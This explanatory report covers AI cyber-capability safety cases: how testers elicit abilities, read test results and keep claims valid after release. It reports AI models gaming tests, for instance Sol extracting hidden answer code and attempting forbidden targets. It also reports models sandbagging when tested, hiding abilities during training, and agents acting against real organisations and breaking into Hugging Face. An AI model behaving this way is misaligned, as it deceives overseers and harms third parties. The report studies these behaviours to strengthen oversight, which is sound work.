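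A single run with a large token budget is affordable, but a whole evaluation is expensive because it needs many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the budget rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is a poor limit for an inability argument, because an attacker who badly wants to get into one particular company might pay for longer runs. The cost per success also can't be calculated if the model never succeeds.

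Attackers are less and less likely to run out of money first. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token run as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 a run, the analyst's $1,000 would buy 11 runs, giving a model that succeeded in 3 of 10 runs about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

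A developer can reasonably skip the largest budgets if the model's score has stopped rising with budget and is still well below the pass mark. The developer can also skip them if the model has reached the pass mark on a small budget, because the inability argument has then failed and more testing cannot change that.

### Further training and teams of models

An attacker who can train a model further may bring out abilities that no prompt would. In supervised fine-tuning, the tester shows the model worked solutions and adjusts it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that a developer has a stronger safety case if a dangerous ability does not appear even after reinforcement learning.

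Further training is harder to arrange than better prompts or longer runs. It requires access to the model's files, people who know how to do it, and either good solutions for the model to copy or tasks that a program can grade. If the model is available only through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning, and no scenario on the list includes theft of the files, a developer may skip further training when testing what attackers could do.

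Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should test what the model can do after further training. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as a hostile user might before it published them. Outside testers seldom do this. AISI thinks its own results may slightly underestimate open models' abilities because nobody fine-tuned the models for the tests.

Attackers can also combine models. In Palisade's best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview made the plan and GPT-4o carried it out. This pair solved 81 tasks, compared with 79 when GPT-4o made its own plans, so adding o1-preview helped little. The gain could be larger on longer attacks, or where one model is weak at a step that another does well.

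Running several models together uses more tokens and takes more engineering, and there are too many combinations to test them all. A reasonable minimum is to pair the model with the best one the attacker could get and compare the pair with each model alone. If the pair does no better than the stronger model, the weaker one adds nothing. A developer can probably skip this test when its model fails every step separately, because a partner would have to complete every step itself.

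### When the model might be holding back

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, would make even a careful test misleading. A model might do this to avoid being shut down or retrained.

A model with a dangerous ability could also score low for more ordinary reasons. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer might try to remove the ability but only hide it. Someone might also train a model to do badly on safety tests. In both cases the model would fail the test without planning to, and an attacker might later recover the ability.

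The template relies mainly on further training to reveal abilities that a model is withholding. A model that has a skill but is withholding it may start using it almost at once after training on a few worked solutions, while a model that lacks the skill should learn little from them. Training changes the model directly and doesn't depend on its cooperation the way prompting does. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could get around this training only if its abilities had increased suddenly and by a large amount. They suggest checking for such jumps by tracking how a family of models improves with size and computing power.

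Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those models. Without training the models, it classified only one correctly, and it wrongly flagged all three that had not been trained to underperform. When allowed to train them, it classified two correctly.

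One result is still encouraging for inability arguments. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every model that was holding back. The second team struggled to identify these models because honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. But a developer making an inability argument can use the higher score without knowing why it rose.

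Testers have good reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The demonstration had to come from the same test, because training on other tasks did not work. A tester who wants to show that a model cannot find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser may have no correct solution to demonstrate. In the final exercise, all the models that were holding back came from one base model, Llama 3.3, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model trained to need a password may be easier to unlock than one that holds back because of its own goals.

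Goemans and colleagues add that fine-tuning can fail even when the model doesn't resist it. The demonstrations may use a method that doesn't suit the model, even though it could have solved the task another way, or the model may learn the examples without applying them to new tasks. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only reward successes that the model produces. *Exploration Hacking* raises the possibility that a model that recognises the purpose of its training might hide its abilities while being trained.

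The template stated in 2024 that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Later evidence has weakened this claim about capability. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which models recognised that they were being tested, behaved differently as a result, and adjusted their performance to resemble a weaker system. In contrived scenarios, models have also schemed to achieve a goal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a target accuracy on a general-knowledge test and measured how far their scores fell. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to underperform in this way.

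In that experiment, the models lowered their scores because someone told them to, which is very different from a model deciding by itself to fail a hacking test. Taylor and colleagues also thought in late 2025 that basic monitoring would probably still catch current models sandbagging. But a developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging by saying that models can't do it. It has to argue that its model had no tendency to sandbag, or that training would have exposed any hidden ability.

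Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse. That may be right for a closed model, since a model that hides an ability from its testers might also withhold it from criminals, but it is less convincing for an open-weight model, which criminals can retrain themselves.

### Attackers with better data, and the safety margin

Some attackers may have better training data than even thorough testers. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of vulnerabilities. Since better demonstrations can produce a better model, the state's fine-tuned version might succeed where the developer's failed. The developer cannot test for this without the data. This limitation matters much less for scenarios about data analysts, who don't have the data either.

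They address both private data and secret improvements by setting the threshold conservatively. If the developer treats the model as dangerous well before it is, attackers can get somewhat more out of it than the testers did without making the conclusion false. In the made-up example, the threshold for finding vulnerabilities was 40%, and non-experts with the model scored 30%. A ten-point margin would lower the threshold to 30%, and the model would no longer count as safe.

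Goemans and colleagues do not suggest how large the margin should be. One way to estimate it is to take the best set-up, remove one improvement at a time and see how far the score falls. When Turtayev and colleagues did this with their agent, keeping the same model to carry out the attacks, it solved between two and eight fewer of the 85 tasks each time. On that test, a margin of ten percentage points would have covered any one of those changes. But they never removed the step of reasoning before each action, which they considered their most important improvement. The margin also might not cover a kind of improvement nobody had thought of, and differences tend to look small on a test where the score is already close to 100%.

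A safety margin large enough to cover the larger gains would rule out nearly every model, including harmless ones. GPT-4o went from solving 26 tasks to solving 79, and GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow test rose from 0.02 to 1.00. A margin can make up for things an attacker knows that the testers could not have known, but only after the testers have used the widely known methods.

An open-weight model needs a bigger margin than one behind an interface, and the recent growth in what models can do with a larger budget suggests that this margin would have to be large.

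## Reading the test results

Once testers have got the best performance they can out of a model, they count each run as a success or a failure. The ideal result for an inability argument is that every run failed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that can do a task occasionally will often fail it a dozen times in a row.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model attempts a task 12 times and fails every time. Its true success rate, p, might be zero, or it might be small but above zero. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of 12 straight failures is

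(1 − p)¹²

To get a 95% upper limit on p, testers find the success rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

They can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 22% of the time. With n failures in n runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. To get the limit below 1%, they need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

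n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That takes 299 straight failures.

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. But if testers ran the same model only 12 times, it would have a 54% chance of failing every run.

| True success rate per run | Chance of 12 straight failures | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
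|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 18% |
| 5% | 54% | 64% |
| 10% | 28% | 88% |
| 22% | 5% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

Twelve failures in twelve attempts nearly rule out a 50% success rate, but they are hardly any evidence against a 1% success rate.

A developer could instead work backwards from an attacker's overall chance of success. To show that an attacker with 20 attempts has less than a 5% chance of ever succeeding, it has to show that the success rate per attempt is below 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. That takes 1,169 straight failures, about 58 for each attempt the attacker gets. Few developers will run a task that many times if it takes hours, so they need evidence besides the count of failures.

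The limit also applies only to the set-up that produced the failures, including its token budget.

### Failing one task many times

Repeating a task helps testers distinguish bad luck from inability on that task, but is much less informative about other tasks. A model might fail one task every time because it lacks a single piece of required knowledge, then break into a different target on the first attempt.

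Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 hacking tasks, 15 times each, and it fails all 300 runs. If every run were independent evidence about hacking in general, the upper limit on the model's success rate would be about 1%. But if the model either always solves a given task or never does, 15 runs of a task give no more evidence than one. The developer then has only 20 independent results, and the model might still be able to solve up to 14% of similar tasks. Even the 14% limit holds only if the developer picked the tasks at random from those that matter to attackers, which nobody can do.

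OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every run on AISI's Zero Energy range, but it averaged a 27% success rate on CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On FrontierCyber, where models work on real software and hardware, Sol succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium ones and 17% of Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so a developer cannot safely assume that a model's success rate falls as the labelled difficulty rises.

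A developer with the budget for 300 runs would usually learn more from running 100 different tasks three times each than from running one task 300 times. But if the claim is about one kind of attack, a few realistic tasks with many runs each might be better.

### How far the failed runs got

Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a run succeeds only if the model completes all of them. Two models can have the same success rate on this test and still differ a lot in how much they would help a person.

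- Model A has a 95% chance at nine of the steps and a 1% chance at the other. It succeeds in 0.95⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.6%, of runs.
- Model B has a 60% chance at every step. It succeeds in 0.6¹⁰, or also about 0.6%, of runs.

In 12 runs, each model would probably fail every time. But if a person could reliably do one step for the model, Model A's success rate would rise to 63%, and Model B's to only 1%. The two models would look equally safe in an inability argument based on the number of completed attacks.

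The testers could tell Model A from Model B by recording where each run failed. Most of Model A's failures would be at the same step, whereas Model B's would be spread across different steps. The testers could then start new runs just after the difficult step and see whether the model finishes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy. Some runs will start outside the network and others with a foothold inside it, which should separate the ability to break in from the ability to move around afterwards.

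Whether a person could supply the missing step depends on the attacker. A data analyst could probably tell a model that it has misread an error message, but couldn't find a zero-day for it. An expert might do both. Attackers can also buy some steps, since criminals sell stolen passwords and access to hacked networks. A developer should compare the missing step with what each attacker on its list could do or buy.

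Counting steps is only a rough measure of progress. A model that completes 30 of 32 steps may have two trivial ones left, or it may have reached the only hard part of the attack. Steps are also hard to count on a range with no planned route, because there is no fixed list. Testers can define milestones instead, such as control of a first account or a first server, but they still have to read what the model did. Runs can reach 100 million tokens, which is too long for anyone to read in full. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps testers follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

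### What an average hides

The average number of steps completed doesn't show whether any run completed the whole attack. If 100 runs average 16 out of 32 steps, the model might have stopped halfway every time, or it might have completed the attack once and averaged just under 16 steps in the other 99 runs. One genuine success disproves the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack, so testers should check whether any apparent success was genuine.

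For this reason, some evaluators report how many tasks a model solved at least once. Irregular used this measure for a set of 22 short challenges, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 20. More attempts can raise this figure but never lower it, so readers need to know how many attempts the model had. If that number isn't reported, a developer could make a model look weak by giving it only one attempt.

An average score on a hacking task also leaves out any harm the model does along the way. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents based on several models attempted one security challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. If every run had the same 8% chance of such action, a tester who did only 12 runs would have had a 36% chance of seeing none.

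### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can by itself find and exploit a way into a business network when the designers have not deliberately left one. Zorz reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture.

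The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defenses include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that automatically protects individual machines. Each model started with a computer that could reach the network but no login for any of the company's accounts. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems and gave it no other guidance.

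| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | None | None |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. AISI was right to leave that run out of the success rate. This choice matters more in an inability argument, because counting crashed runs as failures would make a model look weaker than it is. A developer should decide before testing which faults will void a run.

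GPT-6.2 Astra's runs varied a lot, which the median doesn't show. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median better represents a typical run, but an attacker could start several runs at once and stop the others as soon as one succeeded. A developer estimating the danger should therefore report the fastest and cheapest runs too.

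GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this range, so by the same calculation as for failures, its success rate there is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

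Several features of the test made the break-in easier than a real one. The models had no cyber safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, so the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection. The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well with the simulation. AISI accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models had no logins, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.

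Other features may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The company had no real staff to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most organisations. The range was also smaller than most company networks, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. AISI treats the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them.

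### What Sol's failures would have supported

To use Sol's failures in an inability argument, OpenAI would first have had to show that there was a way into Zero Energy. If AISI had tested only Sol, the model's failures might have meant that the network was secure. The Astra models succeeded from the same starting position, so a route existed, which makes Sol's failures much more informative. The router fault doesn't invalidate this comparison, because it gave all three models the same opportunity.

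Sol failed even though its safeguards were off, no one was trying to stop it, and AISI had unintentionally given it access to internal systems. Because these conditions made the test easier, its failure supports the inability argument more strongly. They are also a reason to be careful about the Astra models' successes, since those models might have failed on a live network.

If AISI gave Sol 12 runs, as it gave the other two models, Sol's failures would support this claim:

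With AISI's tools and budget, and no human help, Sol gains administrative control of this network in less than about 22% of runs.

That is some evidence that Sol did not meet one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, the ability to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. A model that could do this reliably should have succeeded at least once. The result fits OpenAI's earlier rating of Sol as High rather than Critical. But Zero Energy is only one network, and Sol might do better against another hardened target.

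The failures would not support a broader claim that Sol was too weak at hacking to be dangerous. They provide little evidence about the other condition for Critical, which concerns finding zero-days and building exploits for them in many hardened systems. They also could not show that Sol was below High, and its results on Irregular's tests would be strong evidence against that.

AISI notes that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. To answer this objection, a developer would need to show that Sol's progress had levelled off well before its runs ended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so a claim about uplift for data analysts would need a separate test. If Sol had got stuck at the same step in every run, an attacker who could do that step might have been able to complete the attack with Sol's help.

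### Scores that are too high

Memorised answers can make a model look more capable than it is. If a benchmark uses published vulnerabilities, the model may have seen them and their solutions in training. Testers call this contamination.

OpenAI had this concern with ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on this version.

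The 61-point drop may reflect memorisation, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Twenty flaws is also a small sample. If a model solved 8 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 19% to 64%. The lower score still reflected a serious ability. OpenAI found that Astra took full control much more often than Sol on the new set, using far fewer tokens. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

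Contamination usually doesn't weaken an inability argument, because a model that fails even though it may have seen the answers is probably weak. The danger is that a developer will dismiss a high score as memorisation without checking. One way to check is to test the model on software flaws too recent to be in its training data. These flaws stop being useful for this check once a later model's training data includes them, so testers have to keep finding new ones.

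### Scores that are too low

Impossible tasks make a model look less capable than it is. noze reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. If the benchmark's designers are right that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required attack, Astra solved about 61–71% of the solvable tasks. A developer should remove the impossible tasks before comparing a score with a pass mark, or lower the pass mark to match.

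Refusals can make a stronger model score lower than a weaker one. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Suppose that on a hacking benchmark Astra could solve 90% of the tasks it attempted and Sol could solve 30%. If they refused tasks at the same rates as in OpenAI's tests, Astra would score about 8% and Sol about 12%. This is why a score from the public version of a model is almost useless in an inability argument. Testers should at least report refusals separately from failed attempts.

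### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's ability on a set of software tasks before the model's release. It detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same standard agent set-up. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measurement of Sol's ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

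How testers count cheating can change the conclusion. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks honestly, gets the right answer by cheating on 30 and fails the other 50. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as success, 20% if it counts as failure, and about 29% (20 out of 70) if the testers drop the runs with cheating. If an inability argument requires a score below 40%, the developer could make one under either of the last two rules but not under the first.

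Undetected cheating usually makes a score too high, but counting all detected cheating as failure can make it too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. A model that breaks into the system that grades the test has shown the hacking ability being tested, even though it never touched the intended target, so a developer making an inability argument should count this as a success. Reading an answer that someone left in a file shows little skill. For this and other kinds of cheating, the best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again.

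Models differ in how often they cheat, which makes their scores harder to compare. After agents running ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built tests from the benchmark's hardest tasks, with tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks without cheating. A low score would therefore be harder to interpret for Sol than for Astra, because Sol might have spent time on forbidden shortcuts.

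### Tests that reach real systems

The Hugging Face break-in, which ABC News covered in July in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), was one of several incidents that year. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. This was the first sign of the 10 runs in which agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

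AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Both choices help testers find the most a model can do, but they also make the test more dangerous if the model is capable. A developer can't avoid this problem by assuming its model is weak, because that is what the test is supposed to establish.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designed its tests and their environments. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

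These precautions make evidence of inability more expensive to gather, because a tester needs a well-isolated network and people or software to watch each run, as well as the model and the tasks. Withholding internet access also weakens the evidence, though testers could partly make up for this by providing offline copies of public tools and documents.

Running the test 299 times would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy. At its median time, the runs would take about 192 days on a single copy of the range, or 16 days on 12 copies. A model that kept failing would probably cost more per run, because it would continue until it reached its limit. AISI also spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

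A cheap model reduces the computing bill. A 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so 299 such runs would cost about $356. The developer would still need the isolated network and the monitoring, because it could not know that the model was weak until the tests ended.

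## Keeping the case valid after release

A developer tests a model over a few weeks, but people may use it for years. An inability claim that was true on release day can become false even if nobody changes the model, because it also depends on attackers, their tools and their targets.

### How a true claim becomes false

Better scaffolds are probably the most common reason a safety case goes out of date. For example, a case based on GPT-4o's first score on Palisade Research's tasks would have gone out of date when someone published a better agent.

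Cheaper computing can have the same effect. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its runs against a target, and each run costs $50. A data analyst with $1,000 can afford 20 runs, which give an 18% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $5, the analyst can afford 200 runs, and the chance rises to 87%. The developer's test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim that the model lacks dangerous hacking ability.

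Attackers who can train the model further also benefit from worked examples that the testers never had, such as new exploits that researchers publish or solutions that someone shares from a stronger model.

Targets change too. A water company might connect its pumps to the internet, or a newly published flaw in a popular program might give a weak model an easy way into thousands of networks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) mentions that the parts of an attack that don't involve AI could also get easier. If stolen passwords get cheaper, for instance, a model that can't break into a network may become useful to someone who has bought access.

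The developer may also update the model without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so an inability claim should specify the exact version it covers.

A rough way to estimate how long a claim will last is to divide the safety margin by the speed at which attackers' methods improve:

t = (pass mark − score) / r

In the made-up example with the data analyst, non-experts using the model found 30% of the vulnerabilities, and the pass mark was 40%. If better public tools add two percentage points a month (r = 2), the claim holds for about five months. A developer could estimate r by rerunning an older model every month with the newest tools. Improvements often come in jumps, so the developer would be wise to review the case well before the five months are up.

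Google DeepMind set a time limit of this sort in a 2025 safety case, in which it argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The case extended to the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that the limit is informal and not tied to anything measurable. They also point out that the company would spend those months trying to add some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacked, because they make the product more useful. A safety case about hacking has the same problem, since improving a model's programming for paying customers will probably also make it better at writing exploits.

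### Attacks that nobody can test for in advance

For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring and response instead of tests. Goemans and colleagues define a novel attack as one that would use a currently unknown method and depend on speculative AI abilities. The developer must provide evidence that it would notice such an attack and respond in time.

The developer first has to show that its monitoring is adequate. The developer watches how people use the model and what attackers are doing more generally, with help from government agencies, specialist firms and industry groups that share information about attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining automated searches of criminal chat groups with alerts from other companies' security teams. A second source is most useful when it catches attacks the first one misses.

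The developer also needs a revision protocol, a policy document attached to the safety case that explains how to update the case when circumstances change. Finally, it needs an emergency protocol, which sets out how staff will take the model offline if the case is failing.

Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this plan. The first is that harm may happen too quickly for monitoring to prevent it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe two software accidents that show how fast damage can occur. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An attack that spread as quickly could do most of its damage before an AI company had decided how to respond.

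The second defeater is that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. They would lose revenue and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, including defenders, while rivals kept selling. The early evidence would probably also be ambiguous, so managers could easily justify a delay. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision.

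### The seven-day plan

The made-up fragment by Barrett and colleagues sets a deadline for each of these promises, including seven days for a developer to withdraw the model. The percentages below illustrate how confident a reader might be in each step.

| Step | Time limit | Main doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the new kind of attack | 1 day | Past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks | 48% |
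| Revise the safety case | 5 days from detection | None listed | 81% |
| Take the model offline | 1 day from the main safety claim becoming false | Managers may ignore the protocol under pressure | 56% |

Barrett and colleagues put 80% confidence in the assumption that each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. If the four figures are independent, confidence in the whole plan is

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 ≈ 0.17

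Another problem is that the last deadline, as worded, starts when the safety claim becomes false. A novel attack might make the claim false on the first day, but the developer would not know until it had finished revising the case, up to six days later. By then it would already have missed the deadline. The deadline should instead start when the developer concludes that the claim is false.

Detection is the weakest step on these figures, and it probably would be in practice too. The developer controls the other two steps. It could, for example, take the model offline as soon as it detected an attack and revise the case afterwards, which would cut the total from seven days to two but cause more false alarms. But it can't decide how soon it will notice an attack, because attackers work hard to stay hidden. Barrett and colleagues calculate that resolving the doubt about detection would raise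 confidence in the plan from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20%.

Even a plan that works allows seven days of harm, so the fragment also includes the claim that a novel AI-enabled attack would not cause more than $1 billion of harm in that time. The evidence is that no past novel attack cost more than that in the seven days after its detection.

This evidence leaves out what an attack costs before anyone detects it. Suppose an attack costs $100 million a day. If the developer meets every deadline, the model stays online for seven days and the attack costs $700 million, which is under the limit. If detection takes 30 days, the model stays online for 36 days and the attack costs $3.6 billion.

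History is also weak evidence here, because this branch of the argument covers attacks unlike any in the past. The CrowdStrike accident cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, so losses from a single software failure can exceed the limit even without an attacker. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their fragment counts only financial losses. An attack on a hospital could kill people and cost far less than $1 billion.

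Taking the model offline might not end the attack either, because an attacker who already has the exploit code can keep using it. So the limit on harm has to cover the time defenders need to repair their systems, which may be much longer than seven days.

A developer could treat slow detection as a remaining risk and try to estimate its size. Barrett and colleagues doubt that this would work, because nobody can estimate the damage from an attack whose nature is unknown. They suggest that developers might do better to argue that the targeted systems are resilient, meaning that they could withstand an attack and recover.

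### Whether AI has produced new kinds of attack

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that no language model had yet led to a novel attack, and that it was speculative whether future ones would. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly forecast that, up to 2027, AI would improve existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors", as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

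The forecast has held up fairly well. In November 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he was more worried that attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on an enormous scale. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. A developer that watched only for new attack methods could miss the danger from old weaknesses.

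The attack on HAWK is closer to what Goemans and colleagues had in mind. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

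The template defines a cyberattack as malicious activity, so this research on an undeployed system does not count as a novel cyberattack. But an AI model helped find a previously unknown method, so it is hard to keep calling the underlying ability speculative.

HAWK also exposes a gap in the template's definitions. Suppose people had been using HAWK, and a criminal had copied the published method. The attack would be neither conventional, because nobody had seen it in practice, nor novel, because the method was already known. Goemans and colleagues intend every attack to be one or the other, so the simplest fix is to define a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional.

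The developer would still have to decide how different a method must be to count as new. For example, every zero-day is a new flaw, but exploiting zero-days is a familiar technique. Staff would be revising the safety case constantly if each zero-day counted, but might never revise it if only an entirely new class of attack did. The developer could settle this before release by writing down examples of what would and would not count.

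A safety case can also need revision after an attack that uses no new technique. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, any safety case that considered only human attackers needed to be updated.

### Why open-weight models need a stronger case

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the emergency protocol is useless and monitoring is much weaker. The developer can still revise its safety case, but if it then finds that the model is dangerous, it can no longer stop anyone from using it.

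An openly released model needs a margin that lasts beyond the next review, because the developer cannot withdraw the model. If attackers' improving methods raise its score by two percentage points a month and people use the files for two years, the developer needs a margin of 48 points. With a pass mark of 40%, even a model that scored zero would have a margin of only 40 points. The 48-point figure is probably too high, since improvements to a fixed model should eventually slow down.

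AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2 (June 2026). GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 short hacking tasks, and got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the longer cyber ranges.

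AISI treats the result from the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also warns that the estimate does not show whether open models will soon match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The gap also varies by skill. When NIST tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, it never got as far as running its own code on the target in 41 samples, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

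The comparative claim that a model adds little to what attackers already have tends to get easier to make over time. A leading closed model might add a lot of risk on release day and very little seven months later, when attackers can download something similar. The baseline can move even faster among closed models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, nearly matching Mythos Preview's result from weeks earlier.

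Inability claims tend to become harder to make over the same period. A developer whose inability claim has expired may be tempted to switch to a comparative one, which may be true even though the model is no less dangerous than before. The developer should also test the open models that attackers could get, rather than assume they have caught up because seven months have passed. The best open model might still be unable to write browser exploits seven months after a closed model learned to.

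A company releasing open weights should compare its model with other open models. GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but Anthropic could monitor Opus 4.6, ban users and withdraw it. Releasing the same ability without those protections adds risk, even though the ability is four months old.

The lag also limits how long an emergency shutdown is useful. Taking a closed model offline in the first few months may leave attackers without an equally capable alternative, but once a comparable open model exists, they can switch to it the same day.

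### Deciding when to review the case

Engineers call safety cases that nobody looks at after approval "shelf-ware". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on AI safety cases for neglecting the rest of a system's life. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the 112 studies they analysed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release. Company policies can also be vague about updating safety cases after release. Under Google's policy, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

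In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automated way to keep a safety case valid, using a cyber safety case as their example. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in its safety case. When an indicator crosses its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it for staff to recheck. The idea comes from work on self-driving cars. The method suits changes that the developer can foresee and measure, such as the price of a run. It is much less useful for new kinds of attack, because nobody knows which indicator would reveal them.

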